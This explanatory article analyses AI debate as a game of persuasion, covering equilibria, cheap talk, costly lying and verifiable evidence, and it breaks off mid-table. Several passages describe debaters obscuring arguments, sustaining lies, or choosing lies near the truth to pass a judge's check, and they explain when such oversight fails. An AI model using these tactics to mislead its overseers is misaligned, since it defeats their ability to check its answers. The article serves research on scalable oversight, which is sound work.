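# AI debate as a game of persuasion: when it makes answers more accurate

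## How a debate between AI systems is described as a game

In the standard form of AI debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, picks one of the answers after hearing the arguments. Researchers study debate mainly for questions that the judge could not answer reliably alone, such as whether a long proof contains a mistake. They hope that a judge who knows less than the debaters can still learn from them, as a jury without medical training can learn something from two opposing medical experts.

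Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the debaters gain from arguing honestly or dishonestly. This is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI, to address a limit of training on human feedback. Human ratings can be used to train a system as long as people recognise good output when they see it. For example, someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. On harder tasks, the output may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point it out, but the person would then have to judge whether the flaw is real, and the criticism may have flaws of its own. In a debate, the systems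 keep responding to each other until they reach something the person can judge.

Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "reward the debater who said the most useful true thing". Training pushes each debater towards whatever raises its chance of winning. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer.

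Irving and colleagues give the example of a traveller asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge deciding at this point would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses. The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the weakest point in the other's case, so that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals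 is better by watching one game and counting the score.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, a conjecture that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They offer some support, including a theorem about judges who are fast algorithms rather than people, but they say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. If it holds, they hope that debaters who play as well as possible will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

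In the 2018 design, debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experiments often restrict this choice. In their own small test on images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar, reasoning that if the honest side wins against any liar, honesty is the best strategy. Debaters have even less freedom in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where each is instructed to defend a fixed statement for three rounds, treat winning as the primary objective, and never concede.

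### A minimal debate as a game tree

The game starts with a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Two debaters know which it is. One, Pro, must argue that the claim is true, and the other, Con, must argue that it is false. Each sends the judge one message, and the judge, who does not know the truth, picks a side.

Game theorists draw this as a tree. At the root, chance (or "nature") draws the *state*, which is whether the claim under debate is true or false. Each of the two states branches into Pro's possible messages, each of those into Con's possible messages, and each of those into the judge's two verdicts. Every path ends with a payoff of 1 for the debater who wins and −1 for the debater who loses. A game written out like this is in *extensive form*. As Holzman (2012) explains in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, the tree also has to record what each player knows when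 moving, by grouping the positions that a player cannot tell apart. A judge who has heard a given pair of messages could be at either of two positions, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, and has to give the same verdict at both.

The game between Pro and Con is *zero-sum*, because one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. The payoffs don't depend on whether the claim is true, so Pro gets 1 for persuading the judge even if the claim is false.

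Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a fuller version in which the debaters choose answers, exchange many arguments, and face a judge who can make one check on the world. They treat the judge as part of the rules, like the scoring in Go, which leaves a game with two players. The same move makes the minimal debate easy to solve. Suppose each debater can either argue plainly or obscure the issue with a long and confusing argument, and suppose the judge's reactions give Pro these chances of winning when the claim is true (the figures are invented):

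| | Con argues plainly | Con obscures |
|---|---|---|
| **Pro argues plainly** | 80% | 70% |
| **Pro obscures** | 60% | 50% |

Arguing plainly is Pro's *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is Pro's best choice whatever Con does. Con's dominant strategy is to obscure. When both debaters play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form an *equilibrium*. Many games have equilibria but no dominant strategies, which is why *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) treats equilibrium as the more general idea.

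At this equilibrium Pro wins 70 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is the *value* of the game, because Pro can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0.4 by arguing plainly, and Con can keep it from exceeding 0.4 by obscuring. Some games have no equilibrium if each player must pick a single row or column. But von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value if the players can randomise their choices.

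If the claim is false, the roles swap. Con now has the truth on its side, and with an even-handed judge Pro wins only 30 percent of the time. Write *t* for Pro's equilibrium chance of winning when the claim is true, and *f* for Pro's chance when it is false. The verdict is right with probability *t* in a true state and 1 − *f* in a false one, so

accuracy = ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*).

Here that is 70 percent. When the sides are fixed and the claim is equally likely to be true or false, debate is more accurate than a coin toss only to the extent that the game goes differently depending on whether the claim is true.

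In the 2018 design, the debaters choose their own answers. Kovařík and Carey show that this choice is itself a game, in which the payoff for each pair of answers is the value of the argument that would follow. If the claim is true, a debater who answers "true" wins 70 percent of the time against an opponent who answers "false", and half the time against an opponent who agrees. A debater who answers "false" wins 30 percent of the time against "true" and half the time against "false". So "true" is dominant and both debaters give it. When the claim is false, "false" is dominant for the same reason. The debate therefore always produces the right answer, even though this judge would get three in ten contested debates wrong, and this is a large part of debate's appeal as a training method.

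Letting debaters choose their sides can also make the judge less accurate. Suppose the judge leans towards believing the claim, so that *t* is 90 percent and *f* is 60 percent. With fixed sides, accuracy is 65 percent. With free choice, both debaters answer "true" whether or not the claim is true, because that answer is more likely to win, and accuracy drops to 50 percent, the same as chance.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give each player the same payoff, but they may produce different answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. The example assumes that the debaters know the truth, and real models may not. A debater assigned the true answer may not believe it, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own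 Beliefs* (2025) points out, and a debater who believes a false answer may argue for it just as well, which would bring *t* and *f* closer together.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable evidence

Since the payoffs do not directly depend on the truth, any gap between *t* and *f* has to come from what the debaters can say, what they lose by saying it, or what the judge already knows.

*Cheap talk* is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, binds no one and cannot be checked. If the debaters have only cheap talk and the judge has no information of their own, Pro can send the same messages, with the same effect, whether the claim is true or false. The two games are then identical, *t* equals *f*, and accuracy is 50 percent. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it. Accuracy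 is no better if the judge becomes a player who is rewarded for being right and reasons about the debaters' motives, which makes the debate a *signalling game*. The debaters have no reason to say anything informative if the judge ignores them, and the judge is right to ignore them if they say nothing informative. This is called a *babbling equilibrium*. A judge with some private information is in a better position, and *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies one who compares two speakers' cheap talk with a signal of her own.

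A *costly signal* is a message that is harder or more expensive to send when it is false. For example, a long warranty costs a washing machine firm more if its machines often break, so buyers can infer reliability from the warranty. In a debate, lying is harder mostly because it takes effort and risks exposure. Irving and colleagues describe a game, which they played informally, in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Alice honestly says that a small patch is the cat's green eye. Bob is claiming the animal is a dog, so he has to invent another explanation and says the patch is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the patch, and Bob has to invent something else. The 2018 conjecture is, in effect, that debate makes lies hard to sustain in this way.

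*Verifiable evidence* is a statement that a debater can make only if it is true, or one that the judge can check. In the photograph game, each player may reveal a single pixel, and nobody can fake its colour. If Alice misstates the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so when he doesn't, the judge can infer that she told the truth.

Evidence of this kind is useful only if it differs between the states. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine two economists who can each cite at least four genuine examples for their side. A politician who hears four examples from each economist learns nothing. To learn something, the politician needs rules that reveal which economist had more examples to choose from.

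### Judge-mediated debate and multi-agent discussion

The word "debate" also covers a quite different procedure that has no judge. In the "multiagent debate" of *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several language models answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes *judge-mediated debate*, in which participants argue before a judge who decides, from methods that rely on round-robin discussion and a majority vote. *Multi-agent discussion* is a clearer name for the procedure without a judge.

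The incentives in multi-agent discussion have little in common with those in debate. No model wins by defeating another, so none gains by hiding a weakness in its own answer or by looking for one in an answer they all share. The closest textbook case is a pure coordination game, which Holzman describes as the exact opposite of a zero-sum game. His example is two drivers heading towards each other, who are fine if both keep right or both keep left. To the extent that a group of models just moves towards agreement, a shared wrong answer is as stable as a shared right one. The conjecture about lying and refuting does not carry over to this setting, where accuracy depends on whether models with right answers persuade models with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

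### What it means to improve accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is right, so researchers can measure it only on questions whose answers they already know. A claim that debate improves accuracy always compares debate with a baseline, and whether it holds depends a good deal on which baseline is used. The simplest is the *direct answer*, in which the judge or a single model answers with no debate. In *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. A *majority vote*, or self-consistency, takes the most common of several independently sampled answers.

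Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers to each question, and scores as follows. The figures are again invented.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consultancy, with the consultant's side assigned at random | 70% |
| Judge-mediated debate | 76% |
| Direct answer by the judge | 80% |
| Majority vote over several direct answers by the judge | 83% |

An experimenter who compared only the top two rows would report that debate adds six points, even though the judge would have done better by reading no arguments. This can happen because consultancy makes the judge less accurate. Say the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers from the consultant but also half of the wrong ones, which averages out to 70 percent correct. An opponent who exposes some of the bad arguments restores part of the lost accuracy, which looks like a gain when debate is compared only with consultancy.

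Elasky and colleagues object to making the consultant defend an answer it would not endorse, because this can make the baseline artificially weak. They use *open consultancy*, where the model argues for its own solution. With the invented figures, if the consultant picks its own answer and is right 85 percent of the time, the same judge scores 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 84 percent, higher than any score in the table.

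It also matters whose direct answer the debate is compared with. When the debaters are more capable than the judge, their own unaided answers may be more accurate than any verdict the judge reaches. That is a serious objection to debate if the aim is just to get the best available answer, but less so if the aim is to check a model that nobody yet has reason to trust, because the verdict should then be compared with what the judge can do without help.

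A judge can have high raw accuracy without checking anything. If a model solves 74 percent of its problems, a judge who accepts every solution is right 74 percent of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and then averages the two scores.

A majority vote is a more demanding baseline for multi-agent discussion than a single direct answer. Three models that each answer once and revise once produce six answers. Sampling six independent answers and taking the most common one requires a similar number of model calls, and the vote alone removes many errors that do not recur across samples. If a discussion beats a single direct answer but only ties with that vote, the models gained no accuracy from reading each other's answers.

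## Models in which the judge cannot check what is said

When the debaters have only cheap talk and the judge has no knowledge of her own, a debate between two fixed sides cannot make her answer more accurate than her initial guess, however long the debate or capable the debaters. This follows in a few steps from the fact that a zero-sum game has only one value.

### The same game in every state

Suppose that in the minimal debate, Pro and Con can each send exactly the same messages whether the claim is true or false, and the judge sees only the transcript. The argument works for any rule she uses to turn transcripts into verdicts, whether she weighs the points carefully or sides with whoever writes longer sentences.

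Any pair of strategies for Pro and Con leads to the same transcript, and so to the same verdict, whether the claim is true or false. Pro and Con therefore play the same zero-sum game in both states, with the same moves and payoffs. The value of this game is *v*, Pro's chance of winning when both sides play optimally. The strategies that secure this value work equally well in either state, so *t* = *f* = *v*.

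If the claim is true with prior probability *p*, the judge's accuracy is

*pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*).

If the prior probability that Pro is right is 0.6, and the judge sides with Pro with probability *v* whichever side is right, her accuracy is 0.6*v* + 0.4(1 − *v*), or 0.4 + 0.2*v*. This reaches its maximum of 0.6 when she always sides with Pro (*v* = 1), which she could do without a debate. Any rule that lets Con win some of the time makes her less accurate.

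The judge cannot use the debaters' habits to rule more accurately, because a habit can last only while she ignores it. For example, Pro might have two equally good opening arguments and happen to use one when the claim is true and the other when it is false. A judge who noticed this would know whether the claim is true. But if she starts ruling against the opening she associates with false claims, Pro will stop using it. Under her new rule, the debaters again play the same game, with the same value, whether the claim is true or false.

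Letting the debaters choose their own answers makes perfect accuracy possible, but does not make it likely. Suppose the judge accepts any answer the debaters agree on and tosses a coin when they disagree. If each debater wins half the time when they agree, every choice of answer gives a debater a 50 percent chance of winning. Both telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is both stating the opposite of the truth, or both saying "true" every time. The honest equilibrium is also fragile, because if the judge sides with "true" in 51 percent of disagreements, "true" becomes the dominant answer in both states and accuracy falls back to 60 percent.

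### What has to change for the judge to learn something

The derivation depends on several assumptions, and each of them suggests a way for debate to be useful.

These models assume that each debater has the same messages available whether the claim is true or false. The assumption fails if Pro can produce a certain document only when the claim is true. Models with verifiable evidence are based on cases like this.

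Another assumption is that the debaters can find every argument that exists. Suppose instead that the side with the truth finds a convincing argument 80 percent of the time, while the other side finds one only 40 percent of the time. If just one side has a convincing argument, the judge picks that side, and otherwise she tosses a coin. She is then right 70 percent of the time, even though she can't check anything the debaters say. But this depends on convincing arguments being easier to find for the truth. If the two percentages were reversed, she would be right only 30 percent of the time.

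The derivation also assumes that messages take no effort to produce. If a convincing false argument takes more effort than a convincing true one, a debater may decide that lying isn't worth it.

Finally, the judge may know something herself. This makes the game different in the two states, because a judge with a good hunch will side with Pro more often when the claim is true. On its own, though, it doesn't make the debate more useful than a direct answer. Suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the judge has a private hunch that is right 70 percent of the time. When the claim is false, Pro can say what Pro would have said if it were true. When the claim is true, Con can say what Con would have said if it were false. If they both do this, the judge learns nothing from the transcript, so her accuracy is 70 percent at most. If the liar has an even better lie, she does worse.

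The judge's knowledge can make debate worthwhile only if the debaters know details that she can compare with it, beyond whether the answer is yes or no. For example, a judge who remembers that it rained on the day of a robbery can dismiss a witness who describes bright sunshine, even if she doesn't know who the robber was.

### What competitive debate can guarantee

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result. In their setup, two language models each answer a yes-or-no question and give their reasons. These answers and reasons are the starting information, *X*₀. The models then debate, and each one's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer. Let *R*₀ be the lowest error rate that a perfectly rational judge could achieve from *X*₀ alone.

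Chen and colleagues ask what error rate the judge can guarantee if she chooses the best possible rule, but the debaters then settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for her. In symbols, this is

*V* = min over rules *J* of max over equilibria *e* of Pr(the verdict is wrong).

Their Proposition 2.4 states that *V* = *R*₀. The judge can ignore the debate and decide from *X*₀, so she never has to accept an error rate above *R*₀. But whatever rule she uses, the debaters have a babbling equilibrium in which her error rate is at least *R*₀. If the initial answers would let a rational judge be right 75 percent of the time, the highest accuracy that competitive debate can guarantee her is also 75 percent.

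This is a worst-case statement, because the maximum corresponds to the equilibrium that is worst for the judge. Chen and colleagues stress that it is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped judges. They think the debaters in those experiments reached an informative equilibrium, and that the proposition shows only that the incentive to win does not guarantee one.

The conclusion holds in every equilibrium, not only the worst one for the judge. The two debaters' chances of winning always add up to one, so their contest is in effect zero-sum. If they can send the same messages in both states, each debater's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium, and no equilibrium is better for the judge than another. Debate can improve her verdicts only if one of the assumptions fails. The proof assumes no limits on the debaters' ability to argue for either answer. The proposition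 leaves open the empirical questions of how often real debaters face such limits and whether they constrain the false side more.

It also leaves open how real judges behave. A perfectly rational judge can always ignore an uninformative transcript, but a real judge may not recognise that it is uninformative. Chen and colleagues suggest that overconfident claims and invented evidence can make such a judge do worse than the baseline. The baseline already gives the judge a fair amount of help, because *X*₀ includes both debaters' initial answers and reasons. A judge who learns nothing from the debate might still do better with *X*₀ than by answering the question alone.

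### An expert with a small bias

Economists studied advice that cannot be checked long before AI debate, but their models usually assume advisers who care about the decision itself rather than about winning. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models one expert who knows the state of the world and one decision maker who does not. The expert sends a message that does not itself affect either party's payoff, and the decision maker then acts.

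In a car repair, for example, let the state θ be the amount of work the car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner wants the amount of work done, *a*, to equal θ, and her loss is (*a* − θ)². The mechanic wants slightly more work than the car needs, so his loss is (*a* − θ − 0.05)², where 0.05 is his bias.

If the owner believed exact reports, the mechanic would add 0.05 to each. If she subtracted 0.05 to compensate, he would add more. He therefore never reports the exact state in equilibrium, but he can still tell her something by being vague. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the expert divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state is in.

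The mechanic's incentives determine where the cuts fall. When he says that the state is in some interval, the owner does best to choose its midpoint. At a cut between two intervals, the mechanic must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise he would move the cut. His ideal amount of work at that point must therefore be exactly halfway between them. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, and here that difference is 0.2. Three intervals of lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4 add up to 1 if *x* is about 0.133. Four intervals won't fit, because their lengths would add up to 4*x* + 1.2, which is more than 1.

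| Mechanic's message | What it means | Work the owner orders |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | θ is between 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "A fair amount" | θ is between 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "A lot" | θ is between 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

The first cut is correct because, for a car with θ = 0.133, the mechanic's ideal is 0.183, halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. The messages become vaguer towards the top of the scale, the direction in which he likes to exaggerate.

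These three messages reduce the owner's average loss from 0.083 with no advice to 0.016. But the babbling equilibrium still exists, and so does one with only two intervals. As the bias grows, fewer intervals fit, and once it reaches 0.25 only babbling is left. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, but confirms the theorem with a new proof.

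The mechanic's advice is informative because his preferences depend on the state of the car. He would like to do a little too much work on every car, but he doesn't want the owner to rebuild an engine that is nearly new. Pro, the debater assigned to argue that a claim is true, wants the verdict "true" just as much when the claim is false, so there is no state in which Pro would prefer to switch to a different message.

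### What a second expert adds

In a debate, two speakers are meant to keep each other honest. Krishna and Morgan examined whether this works for uncheckable advice in *A model of expertise* (2001), where a decision maker consults two experts one after the other. The experts never reveal everything they know in this arrangement. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. With opposing biases, the decision maker can learn the state completely if she also allows a rebuttal.

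The car example shows roughly why the direction of the biases matters. Suppose the car needs 0.5, the first mechanic's ideal is 0.55, and the second's is 0.45. If the first mechanic talks the owner into 0.6, the second has a reason to object, because he would prefer 0.5. But he wouldn't want to push her down to 0.35, which is further from his ideal than 0.5 is. The owner can therefore learn something from whether he objects. A second mechanic who also liked extra work might accept 0.6 and say nothing.

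In a debate with fixed sides, Con wants the verdict "false" in every state, so Con objects to everything Pro says and the objections carry no information. Krishna and Morgan's results depend on experts who disagree with each other but still want the decision to be reasonably close to the truth. An earlier version of their work, *A Model of Expertise* (1999), states the limit as "a cabinet of extremists is of no value".

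*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when a decision has more than one dimension, a decision maker with two or more experts can typically learn everything they know, however biased the experts are.

Suppose a mayor has to set two budgets, one for roads and one for schools. An engineer and a headteacher both know the right amount for each. The engineer wants to spend 10 million too much on roads and the right amount on schools. The headteacher wants to spend 10 million too much on schools and the right amount on roads. The mayor should ask the engineer about schools and the headteacher about roads. As long as the headteacher reports honestly, the engineer can't affect the roads budget, and he wants the same schools budget as the mayor. The headteacher is in the same position on roads. Neither gains by lying, even if each wanted an extra billion.

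The biases don't have to line up this neatly with the two budgets. Each expert has some direction in which a small change to the plan doesn't involve his bias, and the mayor can rely on his advice about changes in that direction. Two experts are enough if their directions differ. In the working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, the sufficient condition for quadratic losses and simultaneous reports is that the experts' ideal points are linearly independent, meaning that their biases don't lie along a single line.

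Purely opposed experts violate this condition. If the engineer wants to spend 10 million too much on roads and his rival wants to spend 10 million too little, the mayor can trust both about schools but neither about roads. A debate has the same problem. Even if the question has many parts, the debaters care about each part only because it affects who wins, so their interests conflict on all of them.

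Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea in the laboratory. They used a simplified version in which the state has two dimensions with two possible values each, and in equilibrium each sender tells the truth about a different dimension. Receivers extracted more information with two senders. The amount depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on a particular dimension, and partly on how many messages the senders could choose from.

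### An expert against an uninformed rival

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Hörner and Onuchic, models speakers who care only about being chosen, as in a debate. The judge benefits because one of the speakers doesn't know the answer.

The state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the expert, sees it exactly. The other, the quack, knows nothing about it. The speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge considers each equally likely to be. Both speakers send her one message at the same time. She also has a private signal, which is the state plus a random error of at most ε̄ in either direction. She then tries to pick the expert, and each speaker wants her to pick him.

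Hörner and Onuchic show that in the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert reports the true state and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. The judge checks whether each message is within ε̄ of her signal. The expert's message always passes this test. If the quack's message fails, the judge knows who the expert is and learns the state. If both messages pass, the two speakers are equally likely to be the expert, and she needs a way to break the tie.

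If the judge tossed a coin whenever both messages passed the test, the quack would stop picking at random and stay near the middle of the range, where messages are more likely to pass. The judge prevents this by favouring the more extreme message when both pass. Under one such rule, the probability that she chooses the speaker with the more extreme message rises from one half, when both messages are close to 0, to 1 − ε̄/3, when one of them is at the end of the range. With ε̄ = 0.5, the quack's prospects are as follows.

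| Quack's message | Chance of passing the test | Chance of being picked after passing | Overall chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 25% | 83.3% | 20.8% |

All other messages also give him 20.8 percent, so he has no reason to prefer the middle. The rule does not leave the judge worse off, because she applies it only when both speakers are equally likely to be the expert.

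The expert tells the truth even though the rule favours extreme messages, because exaggerating could make his message fail the test, which the truth never does. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert would gain no more by replacing the truth with another message than an uninformed quack would by making the same switch. The rule already reduces the quack's gain to zero, so the expert cannot gain by lying.

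With ε̄ = 0.5, the judge picks the expert 79.2 percent of the time. Her root-mean-square error, on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.12, compared with 0.25 if she answered directly from her signal. A judge who knows more to begin with picks the expert more often, about 95 percent of the time when ε̄ is 0.1 but only 67 percent when it is 1.

Longer debates cannot lower the judge's error rate below what one round of simultaneous messages achieves. Once the expert is telling the truth, the judge and the quack are playing a zero-sum game, because she is right exactly when she doesn't pick him. Under any other procedure, however many rounds it has and whatever rule for choosing the judge commits to in advance, the quack can still claim to be the expert and make up a state. He can therefore secure at least the value of that zero-sum game, which is an error rate of 20.8 percent in the example. If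 the speakers instead report in turn and the second hears the first, the judge does strictly worse in every truthful equilibrium whenever ε̄ is below 0.25.

This result is compatible with Krishna and Morgan's finding that rebuttal can help, because the speakers in the two models want different things. Krishna and Morgan's experts care about how close the decision is to the truth, and another round gives them a chance to act on that. The quack cares only about being picked, and he can bluff in a rebuttal just as he can in an opening statement.

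Hörner and Onuchic mainly have in mind a person who compares answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the source it needs. A developer then uses the person's choices for training. If two equally plausible answers always earned equal rewards, the uninformed chatbot would do best by saying what the person already expected. Favouring the less expected answer in a tie removes that incentive.

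This game has some important limits as a model of debate. The truthful equilibrium is the best one for the judge, but the game has others, including babbling, and nothing forces the speakers to play the truthful one. The proof of honesty also requires the quack's information to be a noisier version of the expert's. The proof fails if each speaker has an independent, imperfect signal of the state.

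For AI debate, the most questionable assumption is probably that the dishonest speaker does not know the truth. One who does can choose a lie close to it. With ε̄ = 0.5 and a true state of 0.4, a report of 0.45 would pass the judge's test 95 percent of the time. An error of that size is harmless if the judge only needs a rough estimate, but it could reverse the answer if the debate is about whether the number exceeds 0.42.

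### When false arguments cost more

If both debaters know the truth and the judge has no useful knowledge of her own, a difference in cost between lying and telling the truth can still let her tell them apart. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two usual assumptions in the economics of communication. Either speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, or lying is free, as in cheap-talk models. A model in which lying is possible but costly falls between the two.

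Suppose winning adds 1 to a debater's payoff, and the judge can see how strong an argument is but not whether it is true. An argument of strength *e* might be one that stays consistent through *e* rounds of questions. Producing it subtracts 0.5*e* from the payoff of a debater defending the truth and 1.25*e* from the payoff of a debater defending a falsehood, who has to keep inventing details that fit together. The judge announces that she will accept any argument of strength *s* or more.

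In the first case, there is a single debater with no opponent. If the claim is true, meeting a standard of *s* leaves the debater with 1 − 0.5*s*, which is worth doing as long as *s* is no more than 2. If the claim is false, it leaves 1 − 1.25*s*, which is negative once *s* is above 0.8. With any standard above 0.8 and up to 2, only an honest debater will therefore meet it, so the judge is always right without verifying anything. At *s* = 1, for example, the honest debater earns 0.5 and the liar would lose 0.25.

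| Required strength | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | What the judge learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | Meets it | Can afford to meet it | Nothing |
| Above 0.8, up to 2 | Meets it | Gives up | The truth |
| Above 2 | Gives up | Gives up | Nothing |

An opponent makes the judge's task easier. Suppose two debaters defend opposite answers, the judge tosses a coin if both meet the standard, and nobody gets the prize if neither does. At a standard of 0.6, the honest debater gains by arguing whatever the other does. The liar would then win only half the time, for an expected prize of 0.5, and the argument would cost 0.75, so the liar gives up. Without an opponent, the same lie would have been worthwhile. With two debaters, any standard above 0.4 is high enough to deter the liar. In this example, competition helps by lowering the expected reward for a lie, and neither debater has to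 refute anything.

The method fails if the honest debater has the higher cost. Some falsehoods are simple and intuitive, while the truth takes a long technical argument to defend. Suppose the honest debater's cost is 1.25*e* and the liar's is 0.5*e*. With no opponent, only the liar will meet a standard between 0.8 and 2, so a judge who trusts strong arguments will accept false claims and reject true ones.

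## Models in which debaters reveal checkable evidence

When a debater can produce a certain document only if the claim is true, the debate can go differently depending on whether the claim is true or false, so the judge can learn from it. How much she learns depends on who holds the evidence, what she knows about the debaters, and how much of the evidence she has time to examine.

### When competing parties reveal everything

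When evidence can be checked, a judge may not need a debate. For example, a landlord knows which of a flat's ten appliances work and can prove that one works by switching it on. A shrewd tenant assumes that any appliance the landlord leaves off is broken. The landlord then does best to switch on everything that works, so the tenant learns the condition of all ten appliances from one self-interested person.

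Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when they can prove what they say. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the relevant facts and what the parties want. The shrewd tenant, for example, knows that there are ten appliances and that the landlord wants a high rent.

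If the decision maker lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition is not enough in general. For example, two letting agents who both earn commission on a flat will both keep quiet about its faulty boiler. But Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can make up for this when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own interests.

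Debate relies on opposed interests. A naive tenant believes what she sees and never wonders what she hasn't been shown, so a landlord who switches on only the six working appliances can leave her thinking that everything in the flat works. A rival landlord who knows the flat equally well and wants her to rent elsewhere will show her the four appliances that don't work. Every fact about the flat helps one of the two landlords, so one of them reveals it, and the tenant learns all the facts without having to think about anyone's motives.

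This works only if both landlords know the facts, each can prove the ones that help him, and the tenant has time to see them all. The time requirement is the obvious difficulty for AI debate, because debate is mainly meant to settle questions with more evidence than the judge can read.

### A judge who can hear only two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, work out the best way to run a debate when time is short. The right decision in their model depends on five aspects of a question, each of which supports one side or the other. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each weekday saying which of two television channels is better that day. Pro argues that channel A is better on most days, and Con argues for channel B. Both debaters have read all five reports, but the judge has read none.

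Each report is equally likely to favour either channel, which gives 32 equally likely states. Pro is right in 16 of them, so a judge who guesses is wrong in 16. A debater can cite only reports that favour his own side, and he can't misquote them. The judge has time for only two reports. With time for three, she could ask Pro to produce three, accept the claim only if he did, and never be wrong. With two, she must choose a procedure and a rule for deciding who has won that together give the fewest wrong verdicts.

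Pro could speak alone and cite two days. If the judge accepts any two, she is wrong in the ten states where exactly two days favor Pro. She makes fewer mistakes if she accepts only two days from Monday to Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday together. When three or more days favor Pro, at least two of them must fall in one of these two groups, so he never loses when he should win. He wins when he should lose only in the four states where exactly two days favor him and both are in the same group. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single speaker gives fewer than four wrong verdicts.

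The debaters could instead cite one day each at the same moment. Under the best rule, the judge treats the week as a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and sides with Con if his day is next to Pro's. In ten of the states, the debate becomes a guessing game. If Pro has only Monday and Tuesday, for example, Con can beat Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but he doesn't know which day Pro will cite. Each side wins half the time, so the judge decides five of these ten states wrongly on average.

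The best procedure is for Pro to cite a day and for Con to reply after hearing it. The judge uses this rule:

| Pro cites | Con wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

This gives three wrong verdicts. If Pro has only Monday and Tuesday, he should lose, but he wins by citing Monday because Con can't reply with Tuesday. Pro also wins when he should lose if he has only Wednesday and Thursday, for the same reason. If he has Monday, Wednesday and Friday, he should win, but he loses because Con has a good reply to each.

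No rule for this procedure can do better. An opening argument wins for Pro only if he also holds every day that Con could use against it, so a rule defines at most five winning sets of days, one for each opening. A one-day set causes at least five wrong verdicts. A two-day set causes one, when Pro holds only those two days. A three-day set causes none, but it covers only one of the ten states in which Pro holds exactly three days and should win.

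If every set has three days or more, at least five of those ten states go uncovered, so there are at least five wrong verdicts. Replacing one set with a two-day set lowers the total to four at best, because a two-day set covers three of the ten states. Two such sets still leave at least one state uncovered, so the total is at least three, from two wrongful wins and one wrongful loss. A third two-day set would raise the number of wrongful wins alone to three.

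| Procedure, with its best rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
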